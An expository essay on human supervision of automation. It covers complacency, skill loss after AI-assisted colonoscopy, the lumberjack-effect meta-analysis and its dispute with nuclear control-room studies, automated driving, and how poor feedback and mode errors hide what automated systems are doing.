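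According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid gave no warning, or do something wrong because the aid recommended it.

### Checking a computer that decides better

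Some monitoring would be hard even for a perfectly attentive operator. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it works properly. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when she disagrees with the computer.

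Trying to check everything a computer does can worsen performance. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a person and computer together performed worse than the person alone. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

Her argument is strongest when checking a decision means making it again, but there is often an easier check. A nurse who can't recalculate a drug rate every second can still see that the patient's fingers have turned white, and a controller who can't work out the most efficient order for 30 aircraft in her head can still see that two of them are too close together. In such cases the person monitoring the system needs independent evidence about the result, but she doesn't have to be better than the computer at producing that result. She does have to know what a good result looks like, which is harder when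 the right values change from hour to hour, as they do when a plant makes chemicals in batches.

### Taking over with rusty skills

Bainbridge argued that people lose physical skills they don't use, especially the finer points of timing and gain, which is how much someone corrects for an error of a given size. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with as few adjustments as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target.

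A simple model shows how much gain matters. If a patient's blood pressure is *e* points from its target and each correction moves it back by *g* × *e*, where *g* is the gain, the remaining error is (1 − *g*) × *e*. With a gain of 1, a single correction removes the error. With a gain of 1.8, a pressure that starts 10 points too low becomes 8 points too high, then 6.4 too low, and takes many corrections to settle. With a gain above 2, each swing is bigger than the one before. Real patients are harder to control because the drug takes time to work, so a nurse who is out of practice may raise the dose again before the first increase has taken effect.

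An operator with good skills can make most of a correction without waiting to see its effect. An operator who has lost those skills must wait for the result, and if it is bad, she may be unable to tell whether the equipment is faulty or she misjudged the correction. She then has to correct her own corrections. Automation has therefore left her with less skill and more work when something is already wrong with the process and she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

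Finding the fault also depends on knowledge that becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. People build this knowledge partly by trying things and seeing what happens, so an operator who learned about the plant only in a classroom may not understand or remember much. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

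An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge observed that this knowledge consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as which tank will need attention next. It takes time to form, so operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer within a minute must act on very little information. The 1951 report made the same point about air traffic controllers, who need to understand the traffic at the moment of an emergency and for a short time before it.

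Tests of airline pilots suggest that thinking skills may be easier to lose than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

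This partly supports Bainbridge. Manual skills lasted better than she feared, at least in pilots who had learned them thoroughly. But a pilot who takes over must know where the aircraft is as well as hold it level. The study was small, and it compared pilots at one point in their careers rather than tracking how their skills changed.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without this help after becoming used to it.

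Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, it was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in about three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for the doctors to get used to the software. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

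Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The doctors may also have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors do much of their searching.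 The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises further doubts. Patients were randomly assigned only after the software arrived, so the assignment could not make patients before and after the change comparable, and Zhou finds it unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned. She also points out that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7 per cent was below the American target of 35 per cent, so the results might not apply to American doctors.

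Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies that used AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have risen if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

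Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues defend their short study period by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, which makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. They suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker could search less thoroughly without losing any skill, much as people in the flight simulation neglected a task they were able to do.

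Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favorably in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors who can count on AI to find growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This could be true, but better work on other parts of the procedure would not help a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for rigorous trials.

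*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance falls after exposure to AI. A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after its removal, and measured how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

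| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any harm comes from switching between working with and without AI, and may disappear once doctors stop using it. This would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill.

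The Norwegian study can't rule out a loss, however. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the others may have improved because they gained experience. Learners may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The colonoscopy research gives hospitals a good reason to measure doctors' performance without AI, but it doesn't yet show that AI reduces their skill.

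### Work that automation adds

Automation creates new tasks, including setting up the system, entering data, keeping track of its mode and handling cases it was not built for. In the 1996 study, for example, anaesthetic teams configured their "normal" screen before every operation.

People make the same sorts of mistakes when setting up equipment as when controlling a process by hand, but they may get less help noticing them. Bainbridge cites evidence that people working manually often see the effects of an error within seconds and correct it. Suppose a nurse means to enter a target pressure of 65 but types 56. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would check the patient's pressure after each change and see that it was too low. The automatic pump, working correctly, brings the pressure to 56 and holds it there. Bainbridge thought designers should perhaps build in the feedback that automation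 removes.

Modes cause trouble because they change what an action does. On an imaginary drug pump, the "up" button might raise the drug rate in manual mode and the target pressure in automatic mode. In Hollnagel and Dekker's mathematical description of such machines, a machine in state *s* that receives input *x* moves to state λ(*s*, *x*) and produces output δ(*s*, *x*). The result depends on *s* as well as *x*, so a nurse who presses the right button in the wrong mode gets the wrong result. If the designers defined no response to an input in that state, the machine may do nothing or return to a default. If they defined the input loosely, the machine may do something nobody intended.

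Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that designers force users to behave like machines, choosing from a fixed set of responses. This describes pumps and menus well, but it fits language models less well because users can phrase a request in almost any way. They don't have to learn a fixed set of commands, but they also have more ways to get something other than what they asked for.

Exceptions are hard to handle because people have to recognise them first. Suppose a doctor deliberately keeps a bleeding patient's pressure low until a surgeon can repair the artery. The pump has no setting for this, so it treats the low pressure as an error and raises the dose. The nurse has to realise that the usual rules don't apply, know how to suspend them and remember to restore them later.

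An operator can't do the tasks automation leaves to her if nobody has told her what the automation does. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to fly the new model. Before the first crash, it had not told them about software that could push the aircraft's nose down, so the crew had to deal with a malfunction in a system they didn't know existed.

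### Where the remedies stop working

Bainbridge suggested several ways to help and acknowledged their limits. She thought that when someone must notice a rare event quickly, the system should provide an alarm, and perhaps even "alarms on alarms". But too many flashing red lights confuse people, and false alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm checks a pump once a minute and goes off wrongly on one check in 1,000. It makes 720 checks in a 12-hour night, so it gives a false alarm on most nights. If the pump really fails once in 2,000 nights, the nurses will hear more than 1,400 false alarms for each real one. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it might then miss the real failure.

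Giving people more to detect might help keep them alert. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But a hospital would not make a pump less reliable for part of the night, and Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the computer. She also suggested having the computer make its decisions in a way that a person can follow, though this may make the system less efficient.

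Her advice on take-over depends on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop.

| Situation | Recommended response | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a patient may die if the drug stops |
| The failure takes only seconds | Build a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs | If engineers can't build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant |
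| There is slightly more time | Drill people in manual responses on a realistic simulator | The drills must cover every type of failure, and a person can perform only so many actions in the time |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and then act | She needs up-to-date knowledge and practice at diagnosis |

To preserve skills, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Operators at one plant she knew of apparently did this on their own, switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors have periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately.

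If a machine does a task better than a person, results get worse when the person practises without it. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little if the software were off for a day. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in nearly 8 per cent more of their patients when they had AI. These doctors may need unaided practice most, but their patients would also lose the most from it.

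Simulators avoid that risk. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic and probably expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

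The need for training grows as automation improves. If a pump fails once in 2,000 nights, a nurse who works with one for 150 nights a year will meet a failure about once in 13 years. If the manufacturer halves the failure rate, she will meet one about every 27 years, and may retire without ever having to take over. Patients are safer overall, but almost all her experience of failures must now come from training. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators, even when they were bought to save money on staff.

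Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker extended her argument to training, procedures and design, where they see the same hostility to human variability. They point out that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in unusual situations. Organisations end up wanting workers who comply nearly all the time and become creative exactly when needed.

This is a good description of what many employers expect, but a nurse can't use it to predict which departures from the rules will be safe. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend studying how people actually work and asking them "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make a system function. On the ward, the answer might be re-levelling the pressure sensor every time someone moves the bed, which a designer could fix by attaching the sensor to the patient's arm. The question is less useful for studying how people take over from the automation,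 because a nurse who has never had to take over can't say how it would go.

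## Does more automation make people worse at handling its failures?

Researchers can study how people take over from automation by making it fail on purpose. In a typical experiment, a computer helps people with a task for a while, then breaks down and leaves them to carry on by hand. Many researchers expect that the more the computer does, the better people and computer will perform together while it works, and the worse people will perform once it fails. This prediction is called the lumberjack effect, a name that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the phrase "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

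The argument that more automation makes people worse at handling its failures is that when a computer does more, people have less work and attend to other things. They then lose track of the automated part and respond slowly or wrongly when it fails. But any of these steps might not happen. For example, a nurse could use the time a pump saves her to watch the patient more closely.

### A navigation experiment

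Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, and Esin Kiris ran one of the early tests, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. There were five levels of help, and at the lowest, people decided alone. At the next four levels, in order, the system recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, and decided everything itself. The researchers measured how well people understood the situation, then made the expert system fail and timed the decisions people made without it.

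After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had taken in the information in front of them but understood less of what it meant. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who only watches a decision doesn't have to work through the reasons for it.

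In the flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people neglected the automation only when they had other work to do. In the navigation experiment, people had no other task and did not report less workload at higher levels of automation, yet their understanding still suffered. Distraction therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the navigation experiment was too short to show what happens to skills over years of use.

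### Ranking systems by degree of automation

To compare experiments on different tasks, researchers rank the systems by degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of the work in a given stage, automates a later stage, or both. For example, one drug pump might only display the patient's blood pressure, a second might also diagnose why it fell, a third might also recommend a drug rate, and a fourth might also change the rate itself. Each pump adds a task to those of the one before, so it has a higher degree of automation.

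This gives an order but doesn't show how far apart the steps are. Nobody can say whether adding a diagnosis is a bigger step than adding a recommendation, so researchers can't rank some pairs of systems.

Real equipment is also often hard to rank by level of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on flight decks that describes how several airlines defined a simple hierarchy of levels for their pilots and later abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and many of the combinations have no obvious place in a single ranking.

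### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation and in which they could rank every pair. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people did. They counted two conditions as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant.

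They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares a manual pump, a pump that suggests a rate and a pump that changes the rate itself, and the researchers measure how well nurses cope after a failure. Three conditions make three pairs. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also has the better performance, and disagrees if it has the worse. When there are no ties,

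τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

If nurses do worse with each step up in automation, all three pairs disagree and τ is −1. If they do best with the manual pump and worst with the pump that only suggests a rate, two pairs disagree and one agrees, so τ is −0.33. If they do best with the manual pump and equally badly with the other two, two pairs disagree and one is a tie. The tie changes the denominator to the square root of 3 × 2, so τ is −0.82.

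Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

All four averages point in the predicted direction, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Performance while the automation was working improved in 12 of 16 experiments and got worse in only one. Manual performance after a failure got worse in five of nine. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 and rose in two. Workload fell in six of 12 and rose sharply in two. The evidence for a fall in workload is weaker than the published *p*-value suggests, because the *t* reported with it, −1.28 from 12 experiments,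 corresponds to a one-tailed *p* of about .11.

Tau also leaves out the size of an effect. It is −1 when a large experiment detects a tiny but consistent decline, and 0 when a small experiment misses a serious one. An average of −0.34 means that people tended to do worse after a failure if they had been using more automation, but they might have been slower by half a second or half a minute. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the benefit of automation is larger than the harm, even though 0.51 is larger than 0.34.

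Another problem is that the fall in the situation awareness figure partly reflects a fall in performance. Some experiments asked people directly what was going on, but Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain mistakes, such as following bad advice from the computer, as signs of poor awareness.

### Between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger or weaker. They saw no clear difference between students and experts, between single and multiple tasks, or between kinds of display, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed one. The trade-off did seem to depend on whether the automation only analysed information or also chose actions.

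In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for performance with working automation and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 overall. Onnasch and colleagues explain this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. A nurse who reads the software's diagnosis but sets the rate herself has to think about the pressure, the present dose and the patient's fingers, so she already knows most of what she needs to take over if the pump stops.

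The explanation is plausible, but very little evidence supports the −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with τ values of −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both experiments. The researchers also found the pattern by searching data they had already collected, so it needs to be tested on new data.

Onnasch and colleagues cautiously advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if it matters that they can resume the work. They did not endorse the popular advice that a medium amount of automation is best, because they saw no point below which more automation had no drawbacks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber with 30 people, shows how mixed a single study's results can be. In the meta-analysis,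 its τ for performance after a failure was almost exactly zero, while awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation.

### Nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that these results apply to skilled professionals. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Two used military personnel on tasks that were not their usual work, and the other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation went with better routine performance in one of the four experiments, worse in another, and no difference in the other two. Only the experiment with controllers measured how well people managed after a failure, and it found no relationship between that and the degree of automation.

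In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. Software guided the operators through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system. Eight crews worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

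Each scenario began with a routine test that opened and closed 16 pilot valves. One failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue, and the crew was expected to shut a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak, occurred later, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the pressure relief system back into use with the same valve still faulty, so the crew had to deal with it again while handling everything else. Many crews did not find the solution immediately, and some never did.

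The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews responded. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. But at higher degrees of automation, the operators rated their cooperation with the software as poorer and reported more problems from being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance results and concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

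### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that it was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in the valve, not the software. In a proper test, the software would stop working, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a serious problem. If software helps people deal with plant faults and keeps working throughout, more automation might well improve their response.

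This is a strong objection, and Jamieson and Skraaning's own earlier summary of the experiment supports it. In 2018 they listed the performance result under routine work, not under work after a failure. But the stuck valve did stop the software from continuing, and the operators had to work out what to do next. It may not have mattered much to them which piece of equipment was to blame.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning have since defended the measure. They argue that the valve problem kept returning, so operators had to keep it in mind throughout, and that pausing a realistic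 simulation to question people disrupts their work. These are good reasons for choosing the measure, but they don't show that operators who rated importance accurately also knew the current state of the plant.

Another concern was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power), and they still found no difference in response time (*p* = .78) or performance (*p* = .70). This largely answers the concern about sample size, but not the one about the missing software failure. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal work made up for any losses in an emergency.

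The two sides also disagree about the operators' ratings. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight because the questions dealt directly with the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. Both could be right, and professionals may also notice that a system leaves them little margin before their performance drops.

The nuclear data are good evidence that trained crews could still handle a fault in the plant when their procedures were more automated. The meta-analysis is fair evidence that students who have just learned a task do worse when a more automated aid breaks down completely. Neither covers an experienced crew whose software recommends the wrong valve. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

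### What counts as a failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that some researchers define automation failure too narrowly, as a sudden and unexplained loss of an automatic function, while others define it so broadly that it includes anything unexpected the automation does. They start from three aviation events and sort failures by how each one comes about.

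In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks, as when a pump loses power or its program contains an error. In a systemic failure, the automation may do what its designers intended but go wrong because of something it depends on. A faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam in 2009 led the automatic throttle to cut engine power as though the aircraft were about to touch down. The pump that cuts the drug because someone has raised the patient's bed is another example. A breakdown in human–automation interaction happens when the design doesn't suit the people using it, such as when a mode changes without the operator noticing.

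The classification helps explain the dispute. The stuck valve was a systemic failure, while the meta-analysis compared how people performed after the automation had broken down completely. These failures may require different abilities. If a pump stops working, the nurse knows at once that she has to take over, but she may have lost the skill to set the rate herself. If the pump is running normally on a false reading, she has to notice the problem before that skill can help. More automation could affect one of these abilities and not the other.

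The stuck valve can be called an automation failure, but the nuclear experiment didn't test the other kinds. Much remains untested. When Kanaan and Donmez reviewed studies of automated driving, they found only two that used a systemic failure.

Most experiments are also unrealistic because they present several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and are better at detecting later ones, so an average over many failures can make them seem better prepared than they would be at work, where failures are rare.

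### Drivers who supervise

Partially automated cars let researchers study ordinary people using automation they can buy. These cars control their own speed and steering in some conditions, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

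Drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the automation was on, a medium effect (0.51). Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver might be checking on the automation, but glances to other places off the road also increased. Workload hardly differed (0.04, *p* = .50). Drivers did somewhat more side tasks, such as using a phone (0.28), but this result came mostly from three simulator samples with a large difference (0.76). On real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant (0.11). Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with no effect on workload or side tasks had gone unpublished. They found no such sign for looking away, so that result is the most solid of the three.

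Automation did not reduce drivers' workload overall, as it should have if supervising the car were easier than driving it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look at other things, which brings the demands on them back to a comfortable level. This fits the results of studies that gave drivers the same side task in both modes. Those drivers reported clearly less workload with the automation on (0.58), as if it had freed capacity that they would otherwise have filled themselves.

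The meta-analysis supports one step in the reasoning behind the trade-off, that people attend less to work a machine is doing. It provides little evidence about the last step, that this inattention makes them worse at handling failures, because Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at take-overs. A driver who glances away more often may still look back in time, and the length of each glance matters as well as the number.

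### When fewer failures lead to as many losses

Even if automation makes people worse at handling failures, it may still be the safer choice, because there are fewer failures to handle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital runs 10,000 infusions. When nurses set the rates by hand, they make 100 serious errors, but they are in practice and correct 90 per cent of them before the patient is harmed, so ten patients are harmed. Automatic pumps fail only 20 times, but the nurses are out of practice and correct only half of the failures in time, so the number of patients harmed is still ten.

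In general, the number of losses is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *r*),

where *N* is the number of runs, *f* is the chance of an error or failure on each run, and *r* is the share from which people recover. The last two rows below change the figures for the pumps.

| Per 10,000 infusions | Errors or failures | Recovered | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, nurses in practice | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Automatic, nurses out of practice | 20 | 50% | 10 |
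| Automatic, nurses train regularly | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| Better pumps, nurses further out of practice | 10 | 20% | 8 |

With 20 failures, the pumps are safer than manual work only if nurses recover from more than half of them. With fewer than ten, the pumps are safer even if nobody ever recovers from a failure. People's ability to take over therefore affects the choice most when automation is much better than manual work but its failures still outnumber the mistakes that practised people make and don't catch. A hospital can't use the meta-analysis to work out whether this applies to its pumps, because ranks don't show whether recovery falls from 90 per cent to 50 or to 89.

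The calculation assumes that all harm is equally bad and that failures happen separately. If one faulty software update stops every pump on a ward, a nurse who could have rescued one patient has to choose which of six to help.

Nurses' recovery rate could also fall from 90 per cent to 50 without any loss of skill if automation prevents the easy errors, such as a slip in typing a rate, and leaves the hard ones, such as a false pressure reading. To tell whether nurses have lost skill or the remaining errors are harder, the hospital would have to give the same simulated failures to nurses who use the pumps and nurses who don't.

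## What goes wrong when people cannot see what a system takes to be true?

A nurse can keep all her skills and still take over badly from a pump if she couldn't see what it was doing beforehand. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), the cognitive scientist Norman argued that this lack of visibility was the real problem with automated cockpits. He agreed that crews lost touch with what was happening, but he blamed poor feedback and thought that even more automation could be safe if it kept people informed.

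### Silent compensation

In one of Norman's cases, an airliner was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the unbalanced aircraft level by turning the control wheel to one side, and neither pilot noticed. The flight engineer saw that a tank was emptying although he wasn't feeding the engines from it. He couldn't explain this, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was gone, the captain noticed the position of the wheel and had the first officer switch off the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll.

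Norman imagines a captain handing control to an autopilot, and then to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain is no longer flying in either case, but as an imbalance grew, the first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot would make the same corrections without reporting them. On a China Airlines 747 in 1985, an autopilot compensated for an engine that was slowly losing power. When it could compensate no further, the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

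A human partner is safer than an autopilot only if the partner speaks up. Norman also describes a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made his routine calls and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated while landing, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman took this as evidence that silence is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying.

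He thought designers leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. He concluded that automation had reached an awkward middle level, able to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or report what it was doing. A programmer could easily add a warning for a fuel imbalance, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would detect any oddity and mention it as tactfully as a good crew member. A language model can now phrase such a remark, but designers still have to decide when it is worth interrupting a busy crew.

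### Why a fault should be obvious

Bainbridge had made a similar point about process plants, where she wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. Suppose a patient's blood pressure would be *u* without the drug, and each unit of drug adds *k* points. To hold the pressure at 65, the pump must deliver

*d* = (65 − *u*)/*k*.

If the patient starts to bleed, *u* falls and *d* rises, but the pressure stays at 65. In an invented example, *u* starts at 55 and falls by five points an hour, each unit of drug adds two points, and the pump can deliver at most 20 units. The dose climbs from 5 units to 20 over six hours, while the pressure stays flat. The pressure starts to fall only after the dose reaches 20 units, and if the pump stopped at that point, the pressure would drop to 25. A nurse watching the dose could notice the problem up to six hours before a nurse watching only the pressure.

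Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements in the variables they control and to "fail obviously". She didn't want computers to get gradually worse before they fail completely, as people often do, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. Others had counted declining gradually as an advantage of people over machines. A failure can be obvious without being abrupt. For example, a pump that is running out of capacity can sound an alarm and keep delivering the drug.

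Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions in a way people can follow, partly so that an operator who disagrees can trace the steps back and see how much of the reasoning she accepts. Suppose a nurse thinks a pale patient needs more of a drug, but the pump has lowered the dose. If she can trace the decision, she finds a reading of 80, a target of 65 and a rule that lowers the dose when the reading is above the target. She accepts the target and the rule but doubts the reading, so she checks the sensor. If she can see only the new dose, she can't tell which part of the decision she disagrees with.

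### Automation surprises and mode errors

Pilots who fly with complex automation often ask "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) cite such questions as signs of automation surprises, a term from their work with Charles Billings. A surprise happens when the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they expected.

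One common cause is a mode error, in which a pilot, like the nurse with the two-mode pump, does something that would be right if a different mode were active. An airliner's flight computer can change modes by itself because of an earlier entry, a condition it senses or its own internal rules. The pilot may then not know which mode is active, why it is active or what the aircraft will do next.

Woods and Sarter drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of how crews worked with the automation. Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than its displays, such as when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there might be little time to recover. In ordinary flying, such errors were occasional and mostly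 harmless. Incident reports can't reliably show how often mode errors happen, because crews can't report the ones they never discover.

Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate instruction, feedback was weak, and the pilots' mental models had gaps. Training contributed to these gaps because airlines taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the others on the job.

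The cockpit did display the active mode, but displaying a fact isn't enough. Woods and Sarter distinguish available data, which are merely present somewhere, from observable data, whose meaning a person can readily extract. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Norman's fuel leak shows the same difference, since the turned wheel was in front of both pilots. In an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report.

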